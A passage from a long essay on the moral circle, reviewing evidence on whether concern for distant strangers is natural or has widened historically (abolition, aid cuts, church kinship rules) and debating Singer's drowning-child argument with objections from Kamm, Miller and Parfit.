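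The researchers take the results to show that identifying with humanity adds concern for outsiders without reducing concern for family. In the first survey, people who identified more with humanity rated outsiders higher and rated family and friends about the same. But nearly everyone rated family and friends close to the maximum, which left little room for differences. The experiment compared the two groups on the gap between concern for family and concern for outsiders, which would also shrink if people cared less about their families.

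In the last survey, the link between identifying with humanity and a smaller gap disappeared among people who said they become overwhelmed when others are in distress. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such people protect themselves by not thinking about those who suffer. More surprisingly, the link also disappeared among people who said they often try to see things from others' point of view. Scores on these two traits were so closely correlated (0.75) that the two results may reflect a single effect. The average age in all four samples was between 23 and 26, so the results are weak evidence about older people in China.

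### Children and distance

If concern for distant people had to be specially taught, we might expect young children to show the least of it. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, asked 406 American adults and children aged five to nine about pairs of strangers. The strangers in each pair lived either within walking distance of each other or a plane flight apart, and only some pairs ate the same food and played the same games. The experimenter explained that people can help others who are far away, for instance by sending money, and then asked whether one stranger would "have to" help the other in a time of need.

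The younger children were more inclined than older children and adults to say yes, and paid less attention to how far apart the two people lived. Differences in food and games mattered only to adults. When the researchers instead described the two strangers as members of the same group or of different groups, participants of all ages thought people had a greater obligation to their own group. Marshall and Wilks conclude that people begin to deny obligations to distant others relatively late in childhood.

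This finding counts against the idea that everyone starts out indifferent to distant people and has to learn to care about them. It is weaker evidence that children do care. The children judged what somebody else should do and gave up nothing themselves, and small children may simply apply a rule that one must always help. Adults have also spent years telling five-year-olds to share. But the contrast between physical distance and group membership is informative. Marshall and Wilks cite research in which distance made no difference to adults' willingness to help once the researchers held constant whether the victim belonged to the same group, how vivid the need was and how effective the help would be. People may care less about those far away mainly because they are usually foreign, unseen and hard to reach.

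An older survey asked American and Indian students how responsible they would feel for donating bone marrow to a cousin, to a stranger in their town and to a stranger on the other side of the world. Both groups felt less responsible for the distant stranger than for the local one, but the Indian students felt more responsible than the Americans in every case. Yet India was one of the least universalist countries in the global survey. Both findings can be true because a person can strongly favour those nearby and still feel a greater duty to a distant stranger than a more even-handed person does. Students do not represent India as a whole, but the contrast suggests that a low universalism score is not necessarily a sign of indifference.

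### Giving more without caring more

Concern can seem to spread when nothing has changed but people's circumstances. Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, write that early humans lacked the knowledge, time and resources to consider anyone beyond their kin and their own group. Resources alone can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that someone wants to make

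ln(own spending) + 0.01 ln(stranger's spending)

as large as possible. The logarithms mean that doubling a person's spending is worth the same at any level, so an extra dollar matters more to someone poor. The 0.01 is how much the stranger counts, and it never changes. The stranger lives on $700 a year.

For a person with income Y, giving up the first dollar costs 1/Y. It is worth 0.01/700, or 1/70,000, to them in the stranger's hands. They will therefore give nothing until their income passes $70,000. Above that, they give until the last dollar is worth the same in both places, which happens when the gift is

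g = (0.01Y − 700)/1.01.

The gift is about $690 at an income of $140,000 and about $2,080 at $280,000. As a share of income, it rises from zero to about 0.5 and then 0.7 per cent. Someone who saw only the bank statements would think this person began to care about the suffering of the poor in middle age.

Cheaper ways of sending money have a similar effect. If half of every dollar disappeared on the way, giving would start only at an income of $140,000, so a reliable bank could turn someone with an income of $100,000 into a donor. If the village also has a widow who lives on $10,000 and has a weight of 0.2, the same person starts to help her at an income of $50,000 and gives the stranger the first dollar at $74,000, when the widow is already getting $4,000 a year. As this person grows richer, their benevolence extends from the household to the village and then abroad, in the order that Lecky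 described, without any change in values.

(At an income of $35,000 the formula gives a negative gift. By these weights alone, the person would like to take about $350 from the stranger. Most people who give nothing to strangers would also refuse to rob them, so they must have some respect for strangers that a small weight does not capture.)

People in rich countries may send more money abroad because they can spare it. That would reconcile the survey with the growth of international charity. Respondents were dividing an imaginary $1,000 that they could not keep, so their own income should not have affected their choices, and those in rich countries did not treat foreigners more equally than those in poor ones. Wealth could still change values as well. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, for example, argue that people become more inclusive when life is safe and prosperous.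 To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same people as they grew richer and repeatedly ask them to divide money that was not their own.

### Compassion and its rivals

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain as a system that learns from rewards, proposes an explanation for why people care about strangers at all. He thinks people have an innate drive that makes it pleasant to see their friends and those they admire happy, and unpleasant to see them suffer. The drive responds to what a person believes as well as what they see, so news of a friend's illness hurts even if the friend is a thousand miles away. If someone thinks of a child abroad as a person and in some sense as a friend, the same drive can make them want to help.

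According to Byrnes, the drive can also fail or reverse. If someone seems unimportant, we feel less, and if we see them as an enemy, their suffering starts to feel good. Because sympathy hurts, people also have a motive to escape it by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is fine, or ceasing to see them as a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend, and thinks part of the explanation is another drive, the wish for approval, which makes it pleasant to imagine that others find us compassionate. Mira may buy nets partly because she feels for the children and partly because she likes to be the sort of person who does.

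Byrnes applies the same idea to organised altruism. He argues that every movement draws on something people already find motivating, such as compassion, justice, spite or indignation, and that nobody has founded a movement to ensure that trees have an even number of leaves. Effective altruism draws mostly on compassion, while xenophobia draws on other drives that are just as innate. Which drives prevail in a person depends on temperament and much else, and Byrnes allows that human nature may not determine the outcome.

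The brain circuit in this account is a hypothesis, which Byrnes supports largely with neuroscience and everyday observation rather than experiments designed to test it. But the general picture fits the evidence better than the view that people are naturally impartial or naturally indifferent to strangers. It would explain why the same person can weep at a film about a famine and ignore the next appeal, and why a label such as "foreigner" can matter more than several thousand miles. It also means that Mira's concern isn't especially admirable for being rooted in human nature, since hatred of foreigners is too.

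We can therefore call some sympathy for strangers natural in the sense that evolved dispositions produce it, though it probably did not evolve because it helped strangers. A preference for one's own family and group is natural in the same sense, and it is also typical, since it appears on average in all kinds of countries. Both seem to need little special teaching, although no study has observed untaught children. The evidence does not identify a natural *amount* of concern. People in the same country divide the money very differently, and neither Mira's weights nor her grandmother's are the natural baseline. The grandmother is right that nobody evolved to buy malaria nets for children overseas, but the same is true of paying a neighbour's school fees. Caring about every stranger as much as about one's own child does look unnatural, in the sense of being rare and hard to sustain.

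## Whether concern has widened over history, and what widened it

Many writers think people have come to care more about strangers over time. Singer calls the shift to a fully universal point of view "the direction in which moral thought has been going since ancient times". Lecky had described much the same movement a century earlier. Both allowed for setbacks, which makes the claim hard to test. Singer describes the course of the expansion as "long and erratic", and if every setback is part of an erratic course, no evidence could count against the claim that concern has grown.

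To be testable, the claim that concern has widened needs a date, a place and a measure. One such version is that people in most countries now give a living foreigner more weight, relative to a compatriot, than people there did in 1700, and that where this weight has fallen, it has usually recovered within a generation or two. This would be false if the change had happened only in Europe and North America, or if the weight had risen and fallen without ending any higher. The claim doesn't cover concern for animals or gods, and it doesn't say that the change was good.

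We have no experiments from 1700 in which people divided money between a compatriot and a foreigner, so we have to infer how much they cared about foreigners from how they harmed them, how they helped them, and what they thought they had to excuse.

### Harming strangers and helping them

The clearest change is in what people think they may do to foreigners. Singer quotes a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC for a man called Pythion, who killed seven men in battle and, according to the inscription, brought sorrow to no one on earth. Whoever wrote it evidently did not count the families of the men he killed. Plato thought Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks and razing their houses, and should do these things only to non-Greeks. In 1864, the first Geneva Convention required armies to care for wounded soldiers of either side, and in 1949 governments agreed to protect civilians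 in enemy hands. Armies still break these rules, but their governments usually deny it or make excuses, whereas Assyrian kings recorded the torture of their foreign enemies in stone as a boast.

Ordinary law changed too. France confiscated the property of foreigners who died there until 1790, when the revolutionary assembly abolished the rule as contrary to human brotherhood. A few years later, Napoleon's legal code limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave the French the same rights, but France dropped that condition in 1819. England did not give foreigners equal rights to inherit until 1870.

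The campaign against the slave trade is the strongest case of widening concern because it was so expensive. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop everyone else's, although the Africans it was protecting could not vote in Britain or repay it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) observes that states often make inexpensive moral efforts such as disaster relief, but almost never ones that sacrifice a lot of income, lives or security. It estimates that this campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, counting lost trade as well as ships. The navy kept up its patrols off West Africa even during the Crimean War, and some politicians tried to end them because of the expense. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes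 on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for them.

Other countries joined in, often under British pressure. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes one of the first international treaty systems, which extended across Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and parts of Africa and allowed force against slave traders. It also describes how abolition became a guiding norm for "civilisational" action, so some of the concern for strangers came with a claim to rule them. The campaign was the first to win mass support from ordinary people for a distant cause, and later humanitarian movements copied how it organised its supporters.

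But starting in 1700 makes the trend look better than an earlier start would. In 1400, no European ships were carrying enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Part of the abolitionists' achievement was ending a harm that Europeans had begun, and a graph that started in 1400 would show a long fall before the rise.

Nearly all of this evidence is about not harming foreigners. The evidence that people now do more to help them is weaker, and much of it comes from foreign aid.

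### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the 34 mostly rich countries that report their aid gave a combined $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 per cent of their national income. That is about $130 from someone with an income of $50,000. By Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, the campaign against the slave trade would have cost the same person nearly $1,000 a year.

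Aid grew by about a third between 2019 and 2023, then fell by 6.1 per cent in 2024 and by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three quarters of the drop in 2025. Another 25 countries also gave less, and only eight gave more.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that aid will fall a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, to $152 billion (in 2024 prices, and by a slightly different count). That would be 0.23 per cent of national income, the lowest level since 2014. Aid for health has fallen most. Aid for malaria control, the cause that Mira supports, may fall by as much as 59.6 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Even the 2025 figures are provisional, as the OECD planned to publish final ones only in December 2026.

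The donors cut aid even though their economies grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. The OECD calculates that aid would have risen slightly in 2026 if they had kept giving the same share of their income. It calls the cuts "policy choices", and lists pressure on budgets, international tension and defence spending among the reasons. But a government that cares about foreigners as much as before can still choose to give less, because it will move money from aid to defence if it now thinks that its own citizens are in danger.

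Government aid budgets also don't always reflect voters' views. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, cites a 2017 poll in which 57 per cent of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, while 6 per cent thought it spent too little. American aid could therefore fall by more than half without voters caring any less about foreigners, and the earlier growth in aid doesn't show that voters had come to care more. Some aid also doesn't go to the world's poorest people. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including money from the European Union's institutions, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Donors spent another $23 billion on refugees within their own borders.

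The cuts count against the bolder claim that rich countries had come to see helping foreigners as an obligation like paying pensions, since no government would expect to cut pensions by more than half in a year and stay in office. The cuts don't refute the claim about weights since 1700, which allows for a fall that lasts a generation. We may not know until the 2050s whether this fall is a setback or the end of a trend.

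### What left the circle

This record covers only the gains. *The Narrowing Circle* describes losses, including one at New College, Oxford, which William of Wykeham founded in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul. If money ran short, they were to keep the ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers and let everyone else go. The college now has one chaplain, and its members pray for Wykeham twice a year.

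C. S. Lewis's remark about witches suggests a test: would people today act as their ancestors did if they believed what their ancestors believed? If the Fellows of New College became convinced that Wykeham was suffering in purgatory and that their prayers would shorten his time there, most of them would surely pray. So the Fellows' concern for him ended mainly because their factual beliefs changed. The same is true of the Greek gods. A city that believed Apollo might send a plague would repair his temple, but partly out of fear and not for his sake, so it is doubtful how far the gods were ever in the moral circle.

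Belief doesn't explain everything, though. As the essay points out, most people are still religious, yet sacred places rarely prevent profitable building. Perhaps believers care less about such places than they used to, or believe less firmly than they say.

The wishes of the dead are a clearer case of changed concern. Nobody doubts that past benefactors existed or what they wanted, but English common law forbids most trusts that would tie up property for ever. A Fellow who doesn't believe in purgatory could still think that the college owes Wykeham the prayers he paid for. If hardly anyone thinks so, people have changed their minds about what they owe the dead as well as about what happens after death.

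The treatment of prisoners is harder to reconcile with steady widening because prisoners are living human beings. The essay quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement every day, and questions whether this is kinder than the floggings of the past. It also describes judicial torture as cyclical: in parts of northern Europe, torture became common under Roman rule, declined, returned when the new centralised states revived Roman law, and then declined again. No change in factual belief explains this, since everyone knows that prisoners exist and can suffer. But most prisoners are compatriots of the people who lock them up, so their treatment doesn't contradict the claim that concern for foreigners has grown. It shows that people can come to care more about strangers overseas while caring very little about some strangers nearby.

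Singer has a different answer for trees and mountains. They feel nothing, so nothing we do can matter to them, and including them in the circle would lead to the same decisions as leaving them out. This reasoning applies to a sacred mountain if no spirit lives there, but not to gods, who would have wishes if they existed, and certainly not to prisoners.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer accepts in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that the moral circle has contracted, but he would be surprised if most of the contractions were not justified. He describes staying in a village church that had become a holiday home, and suspects that people enjoy the building more now than when priests used it to threaten peasants with damnation. His other examples are that courts no longer put animals on trial, and that Germany in 1919 and Italy in 1946 ended the legal recognition of their nobility. But Sauer is judging these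 changes by present values, and the peasants might have thought that he had lost something important.

Sauer's best example is the nobility, but it hardly looks like a contraction if we think in terms of the weight each person is given. Suppose the law counts a duke as five and a peasant as one, and a new constitution counts both as one. The duke has lost some of his standing, but the weights have become more equal, as they also do when people come to care more about foreigners. Sauer also usefully points out that people who dehumanise a minority usually describe it as vicious or disgusting rather than forgetting about it, which amounts to giving its members a negative weight.

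The claim about living foreigners could still be true, but these exits make it harder to see it as part of a general law that people come to care about more and more things. *The Narrowing Circle* asks whether the circle has expanded or merely shifted, and foreigners could have gained in either case.

### Why then, and not earlier?

Singer attributes the widening to reasoning. Anyone who defends their conduct to their own group has to give reasons that others in the group can accept, and "because it benefits me" is not one of them. Eventually, someone will ask why "because it benefits us" is any better as a reason for harming foreigners. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they meant to go.

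This leaves the timing unexplained. *The Narrowing Circle* points out that philosophers had argued about ethics for over two thousand years before the changes of the last few centuries, and that the changes came in jumps that do not match how many people were thinking about ethics. Singer draws part of an answer from a 1944 study of American race relations by the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Myrdal thought that education, travel and public debate were forcing people to defend their prejudices to others, and that both sides in these debates tended to appeal to principles about all human beings. If so, reasoning has more effect once people are literate, mobile and free to argue, which makes those circumstances at least as important as the arguments.

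Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) has the most detailed theory of those circumstances. Brownstein and Kelly's review of the book quotes its comparison of hostility to outsiders with the armour of water fleas. Some of these tiny animals grow spines or helmets only if they detect chemicals given off by predators.

Buchanan and Powell think human morality is flexible in a similar way. Strangers could become our ancestors' partners in trade or marriage, but they could also bring disease, compete for food or attack. People who were always friendly or always hostile would have done worse, so natural selection favoured those who could adjust. People tend to keep their concern for their own group when they notice signs of danger from outsiders, and to become more open when they don't. As a country grows richer, hunger, epidemics and raids become rarer, so more people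 grow up without those signs. They are then freer to criticise the rules they have inherited and to ask what they owe to foreigners.

On this theory, people become less generous if they only *perceive* a threat, so a politician can make them less generous by persuading them that foreigners are dangerous. The theory also predicts that concern can narrow again after widening. Brownstein and Kelly worry that climate change will narrow it by making life harsher for much of the world. The aid cuts fit the theory, since donors were worried about security at the time, but a shortage of money for defence would explain them equally well.

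Other evidence is less favourable to Buchanan and Powell. In the global survey by Cappelen and colleagues, people in rich countries treated foreigners no more equally than people in poor countries did. Buchanan and Powell could answer that people in rich countries can still feel threatened, but then we would need to measure how threatened people feel, not just how rich they are.

Cofnas raises a different objection. The treatment of women has improved enormously, but men had oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what they wanted, not because men saw them as a dangerous out-group that carried disease or might attack. The theory could be wrong about women and still be right about distant strangers, who really are an out-group. But the slave trade suggests that the problem is more general. The Africans whom Liverpool merchants shipped across the Atlantic were no threat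 to Liverpool, yet the merchants ignored their interests because it was profitable and the Africans could not stop them. So feeling safe from people is not enough to make us care about them, though it may still be necessary.

### Cousins and the medieval Church

Brownstein and Kelly also think that Buchanan and Powell are too quick to dismiss cultural evolution. British abolitionism relied on norms and institutions that had developed over many generations, even though its success can look sudden. According to one theory, some of these norms and institutions grew out of rules about marriage.

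Jonathan Schulz, an economist who helped develop the theory, told the Harvard Gazette that European kinship was once much like kinship elsewhere (*Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties*, 2019). During the Middle Ages, the Western Church, which later became the Roman Catholic Church, began to ban marriages between cousins and other relatives. Cousin marriage keeps land and loyalty within the extended family. When it is banned, young people have to look further away for a spouse, and large families gradually lose their hold on their members. Couples set up their own households and come to depend on non-relatives for work, credit and protection. Trusting strangers and following rules that apply to everyone become useful in such a society, so parents teach their children to do both.

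*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) tested this theory with 24 psychological measures, including trust in strangers, conformity and individualism. It scored each population on the strength of its traditional kinship ties, using customs such as cousin marriage, polygamy and extended families living together, and calculated how long each had lived under the Western Church before 1500. In general, populations that had spent longer under the Church had weaker kinship ties, and those with weaker ties were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers.

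The researchers found similar patterns when they compared regions within Europe, and when they compared the children of immigrants from different places who had grown up in the same European country. The second comparison is the most informative because these children share a government, an economy and often a school system, so the differences between them are more likely to come from what their families taught them. Real behaviour followed the same pattern. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that diplomats in New York from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get parking tickets and less likely to pay them.

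The main criticism is that these are all correlations. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the Church may have adopted its rules in communities where family ties were already weakening for other reasons. They also say many of their tests of whether the Church influenced people's psychology through kinship had too little statistical power to give precise estimates. Countries that spent centuries under the same Church also have much else in common.

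Trusting strangers also differs from caring about them. If Mira trusts a shopkeeper she has never met, she expects something in return, but she can care about a child abroad without expecting anything back. The Atlantic slave trade shows how much the two can differ. The countries that ran it had lived under the Church's marriage rules for centuries. Weaker family ties may have helped people form associations with non-relatives, including committees against slavery, but those weaker ties also helped people form companies that traded in slaves.

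The researchers see trade-offs in the change. One of them, Jonathan Beauchamp, says that close families provide a financial safety net.

### Trade, protest and luck

Trade might widen concern because it makes foreigners useful. A merchant who cheats them loses their business, and one who learns what they want can sell them more. Cofnas discusses the philosopher Jeroen Hopster's suggestion that countries which depend on one another for goods and information tend to develop similar values. On this view, it is partly an accident that the shared values are now fairly liberal. But trade gives people most reason to consider those who can trade with them, and distant strangers have nothing to offer in return. Trade can also give people a reason to do harm, as it did with slavery.

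Cofnas puts more weight on protest. Most people dislike being bullied by the powerful, and they demand better rules for themselves when they get the chance. Their success encourages others. The American colonists declared that all men are created equal while many of them owned slaves, which gave the opponents of slavery a principle to hold them to. Black Americans later did much to win their own civil rights, as colonised peoples did to end the empires that ruled them. Cofnas adds that as societies become safer, people see less violence, become more sensitive to it and find it easier to sympathise with outsiders.

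The first process works best for people who can make trouble. The philosopher Peter Railton expected an uneven trend towards including the interests of any group that can mobilise to some extent. A child with malaria cannot strike or vote against a government on another continent. Buchanan and Powell reply to Railton that people have also become more concerned about animals, which cannot organise. Protest helps explain why governments stopped harming foreigners in their colonies, but it explains little of why Mira buys nets. To explain that, Cofnas has to rely on the second process, which is close to Buchanan and Powell's theory. He also thinks this process has not gone very far, since no mainstream politician proposes sharing a country's resources with the whole world according to need.

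Abolition may also have needed some luck. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says the British movement began in the late 1780s, and not earlier, largely because the American Revolution and its aftermath changed political and moral values in Britain and led a small group of people to take up the cause. If he is right, a different outcome in America could have delayed the movement, perhaps for a long time.

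### A likely result or an accident

Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that concern is likely to widen wherever people become safe and prosperous, and Cofnas's account of how peaceful societies become more sympathetic implies the same. Singer's theory implies that concern is likely to widen wherever people can argue freely. If the marriage rules of the medieval Church were essential, wider concern arose through an accident of one region's history, and other regions have since imported it or had it imposed on them. Brown's account implies that at least the timing was accidental. Explanations based on protest and trade fall between the likely and the accidental, because both occur everywhere but help distant strangers only in some circumstances.

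Safety and wealth probably make it easier for people to stop treating foreigners as enemies, but whether they go on to help them seems to depend much more on particular movements, religions and governments. Ethiopians scored as the most universalist people in the global survey, though Ethiopia is poor and was never under the medieval Western Church. (Its own ancient church also restricts marriage between relatives, so weaker kinship could still be part of the explanation.) One of the world's richest countries made the largest aid cut on record.

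If China had industrialised before Europe, Buchanan and Powell would expect people there to have become concerned about foreigners in much the same way. Schulz and colleagues would expect less of this, unless something else had weakened the Chinese clans. The closest we can get to a test is probably to look at the Asian countries that have grown rich quickly without a medieval history like Europe's. If people there came to treat foreigners more equally as life became safer, that would be good evidence that the widening did not depend on Europe's past, provided they had not copied it from European schools and films.

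## Arguments that wider concern is an improvement

Even if Mira cares about children abroad only because medieval bishops stopped cousins from marrying, she may still be right to care. Philosophers have four main arguments for this, which start from the case of a drowning child, the need to give reasons for what we do, a choice made by people who don't know their own place in the world, and the mistakes of the past. If they work, some show only that Mira's grandmother should have given famine victims more weight than she did, while others show that both women should give a child abroad as much weight as the child next door.

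### The child in the pond

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries who gave nothing were doing wrong, and not just failing to be generous. His argument has three premises:

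1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving money to famine relief, we can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.

It follows that we ought to give. The second premise is Singer's strong principle. He also offers a weak one, that we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. To illustrate it, he imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy his clothes, but he plainly ought to do it.

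The strong principle requires us to keep giving until another gift would cause us and our dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which amounts to giving everyone a weight of 1. The donor in the earlier example, who gave a stranger a weight of 0.01, kept the first $70,000 of income. With a weight of 1 and enough strangers living on $700 a year, the same donor would end up with little more than $700. Singer accepts this consequence and thinks the strong principle is correct. The weak principle lets people stop much earlier, because becoming destitute is a significant sacrifice.

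Under the strong principle, Mira's grandmother was wrong to spend her coins on the widow, because the money would have done thirty times as much good overseas. The weak principle allows her choice, because the widow would have gone without if she had sent the coins to the famine appeal, and that is a morally significant loss. It would not allow her to spend the coins on a second Sunday hat.

The pond case is good evidence for the weak principle, because hardly anyone thinks they may let a child drown to keep their clothes clean. But nobody in the case gives up anything important, so it is poor evidence for the strong principle. A person can consistently believe that they must wade in to save the child and that they need not sell their house to save one.

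The weak principle also has a loophole because, as the philosopher John Arthur objected, people might sincerely regard dressing well as morally significant. In a later postscript, Singer agrees that this would not be obviously irrational, and concludes that the weak principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. He still thinks most people would admit to spending a good deal on things that don't matter by their own standards. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, a study guide to the paper, suggests that someone who calls designer clothes a vital part of their identity can test this by asking whether they would let a child drown to keep the clothes.

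### Ten yards and ten thousand miles

Both principles ignore distance. In Singer's view, it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He did not think this needed much defence, and in *Outsiders* (2004) he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed that distance itself makes no moral difference. But in *Rescue and Harm* (1999), the philosopher Frances Kamm had already asked whether distance alters our obligations, and she argues that it can.

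Most of the usual reasons for putting people nearby first don't depend on distance itself. *Fellow Strangers* (Hartford 2021) examines several of them. People nearby are more often friends or fellow citizens, but a child drowning in a pond may be a stranger, and the duty to save them would feel just as strong on a foreign holiday. Help is often more reliable close to home, but it need not be. A drowning child is harder to ignore than an email, and saving one seems to solve the whole problem, whereas world poverty looks endless. These last two differences affect how we feel, but a child abroad has just as much to lose.

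To find out whether distance matters in itself, Kamm compares cases that differ only in distance. In such a pair, a warning light might tell you that a child has fallen into a pond, and only you can save them, by putting £500 into a machine that lowers a net. In one case the pond is behind the wall next to you, and in the other it is 300 miles away. Anyone who feels a stronger duty to the child behind the wall has some reason to think that distance matters in itself. Kamm also imagines people with arms long enough to reach across India, which raises the question of whether we should measure nearness from a person's body or from their means of helping. According to a review of her book *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that if we deny that distance matters, we must also give up many common intuitions about our greater responsibility for victims and threats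 that are near us, or near things we control.

The study guide's reply is a case in which the pond is in another country and we can save the child by pressing a button and paying a fee. Surely we ought to press it, but this shows only that we have a duty to the distant child. Kamm can agree and still hold that we have a stronger duty to the child nearby. Research cited by Marshall and Wilks is a more serious problem for her, because it found that distance alone made no difference to adults' willingness to help. If that holds generally, the intuitions she relies on may come from factors she meant to exclude. Even if she is right, a somewhat weaker duty to distant people would not justify giving them a hundredth of a neighbour's weight, as the grandmother did.

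David Miller makes a different objection in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He agrees that distance has no moral significance in itself, but thinks the duty to save the child comes from a direct encounter between two people. Usually only the rescuer can save the victim, the two meet face to face, and the victim is within a space over which the rescuer claims some control. A famine appeal normally has none of these features. Miller imagines a man hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where a relief operation will stall without him. Miller believes the man must still stop for a drowning child. If so, his duty can't simply be to prevent as much harm as possible. A defender of Singer could answer that the man should catch his plane, or that stopping is a good general rule because a rescue on the spot is more certain to succeed.

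Miller's account weakens the step from the pond to the famine, since the duty may depend on something the famine lacks. But he allows for exceptions, such as a drone operator who sees someone in danger through a remote camera and is the only person who can save them. He also says that anyone who can help a victim has *some* reason to do so, however far away the victim is. He denies only that each distant victim has a right to a particular person's help. So Mira could accept Miller's account and keep buying nets.

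Hartford offers another explanation for the difference between the cases, arguing that how wrong an act is and how much we should blame someone for it are separate questions. A man who walks past a drowning child shows gross indifference to other people, whereas someone who deletes an email appeal may care about others as much as most of us do. The two omissions could be equally wrong even though the first deserves far more blame. If so, our horror at the man by the pond is a poor guide to what we owe people elsewhere. Similarly, the grandmother could have been mistaken about the famine without being callous.

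### Other rescuers and endless ponds

Millions of other people could have helped the refugees, and many of them were richer than Singer's readers. Singer considers the argument that nobody has to give more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in the same position gave that much. This would be a good argument if everyone were giving £5. But raising the £464 million the refugees needed would take nearly 93 million donors at that rate, and that many people had not given.

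Miller thinks fairness matters more than this. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, he argues that if five people could each save one of five drowning swimmers and four walk away, the fifth does not inherit the others' duties. Similarly, if two people damage a borrowed car and one refuses to pay half the repair bill, the other still owes only half. But Miller adds that the fifth person will often have a humanitarian duty to save the remaining swimmers. Nobody may enforce this duty, but it would still be wrong to ignore it. The study guide points out that although it is unfair for a rescuer to have to do more than their share, it is much more unfair for a child to drown. So on either view, having done one's share is at best a partial excuse.

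It is harder to say when a rescuer may stop. We rarely come across drowning children, but there is always someone in desperate poverty, so a fairer comparison is with an endless row of ponds. Most people think the rescuer may eventually go home, even though another child will drown. Singer replies that few of us do everything we ought to do, and that this is a criticism of us, not of the principle. He adds that our sense of what is too much depends on what people around us do. Where giving 5 per cent of one's income counts as very generous, giving half sounds absurd. In a 2014 book on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that if a high standard puts people off giving, a utilitarian should publicly recommend a lower one.

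These replies explain how the strong principle could be true even though it seems excessive, but they are not reasons to believe it. The weak principle gives a better answer to the endless ponds if we judge sacrifices as a whole, since giving up every second of your life is not trivial even though each second is. The study guide concludes that people may keep the friendships and projects that matter most to them, but should cut back on spending that adds little to their lives. Mira, with a tenth of her pay going to nets, may already be doing roughly what the weak principle requires, but most people in rich countries are not.

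### Giving reasons to outsiders

In his postscript, Singer defends the strong principle on the grounds that some impartiality is part of what it means to make a moral judgement. *The Expanding Circle* argues for equal concern using the same reasoning that Singer thinks spread concern in the past. If I can't justify my conduct to my group by saying that it benefits me, because nobody else has reason to give me a special place, then my group can't justify its conduct to outsiders by saying that it benefits us. That seems to leave only reasons that count everyone's interests equally. But the grandmother can also reply that everyone should put their own people first. This rule gives no special place to her or her village, since it also requires the famine victims' neighbours to put the victims first, and it is as consistent as the rule that everyone counts equally.

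The same gap appears in Sidgwick's ethics. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer reduce Sidgwick's supposedly self-evident principles to three, according to Schultz's review of the book. One concerns prudence. The axiom of justice holds that what is right for one person is right for anyone in similar circumstances, and the axiom of benevolence holds that other people's good is just as important as one's own. The grandmother can accept the axiom of justice and reject the axiom of benevolence. She could even agree that nobody's good matters more "from the point of view of the universe" and still ask why she should act from that point of view rather than her own. Sidgwick never found a satisfactory answer to egoists who asked this, and he left rational egoism as a rival to benevolence.

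De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that being rational involves more than being consistent. It also involves rejecting arbitrary distinctions. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He treats all Tuesdays alike, so he is consistent, but he seems irrational because pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday. If favouring one's own group were like this, the grandmother's rule would fail. But it is much easier to see that the day of the week is arbitrary than to see that being someone's daughter is. Nearly everyone thinks parents have a good reason to save their own child first. To call that arbitrary, one must already believe that relationships are not reasons. (De Lazari-Radek and Singer also use evolution against egoism, which belongs with the debate over whether a belief's origin can discredit it.)

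Parfit gives another reason to doubt the grandmother's rule. Suppose two parents can each give either a benefit of 10 to their own child or a benefit of 15 to the other's. If both help their own child, each child gets 10, but if both help the other's child, each gets 15. So people who care most about their own children can have reason to want a shared rule that sometimes tells them to help someone else's. Such a rule works well between neighbours, but it doesn't help a mother in a malarial village, who has no way to benefit Mira's daughter in return.

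An appeal to consistency can still support some concern for distant strangers. Suppose the grandmother thinks that if famine struck her own village, rich foreigners would have a duty to send food. She must then accept the same duty when famine strikes theirs, if she can afford to help. She could avoid this by denying that her village would have any claim on foreigners, but she would have to mean it while picturing her own children hungry. The argument applies only to people who would claim such help, and it does not support equal concern for strangers, because the grandmother might expect a rich foreigner to give up a good dinner for her village but not their own child's schooling.

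### Choosing without knowing who you will be

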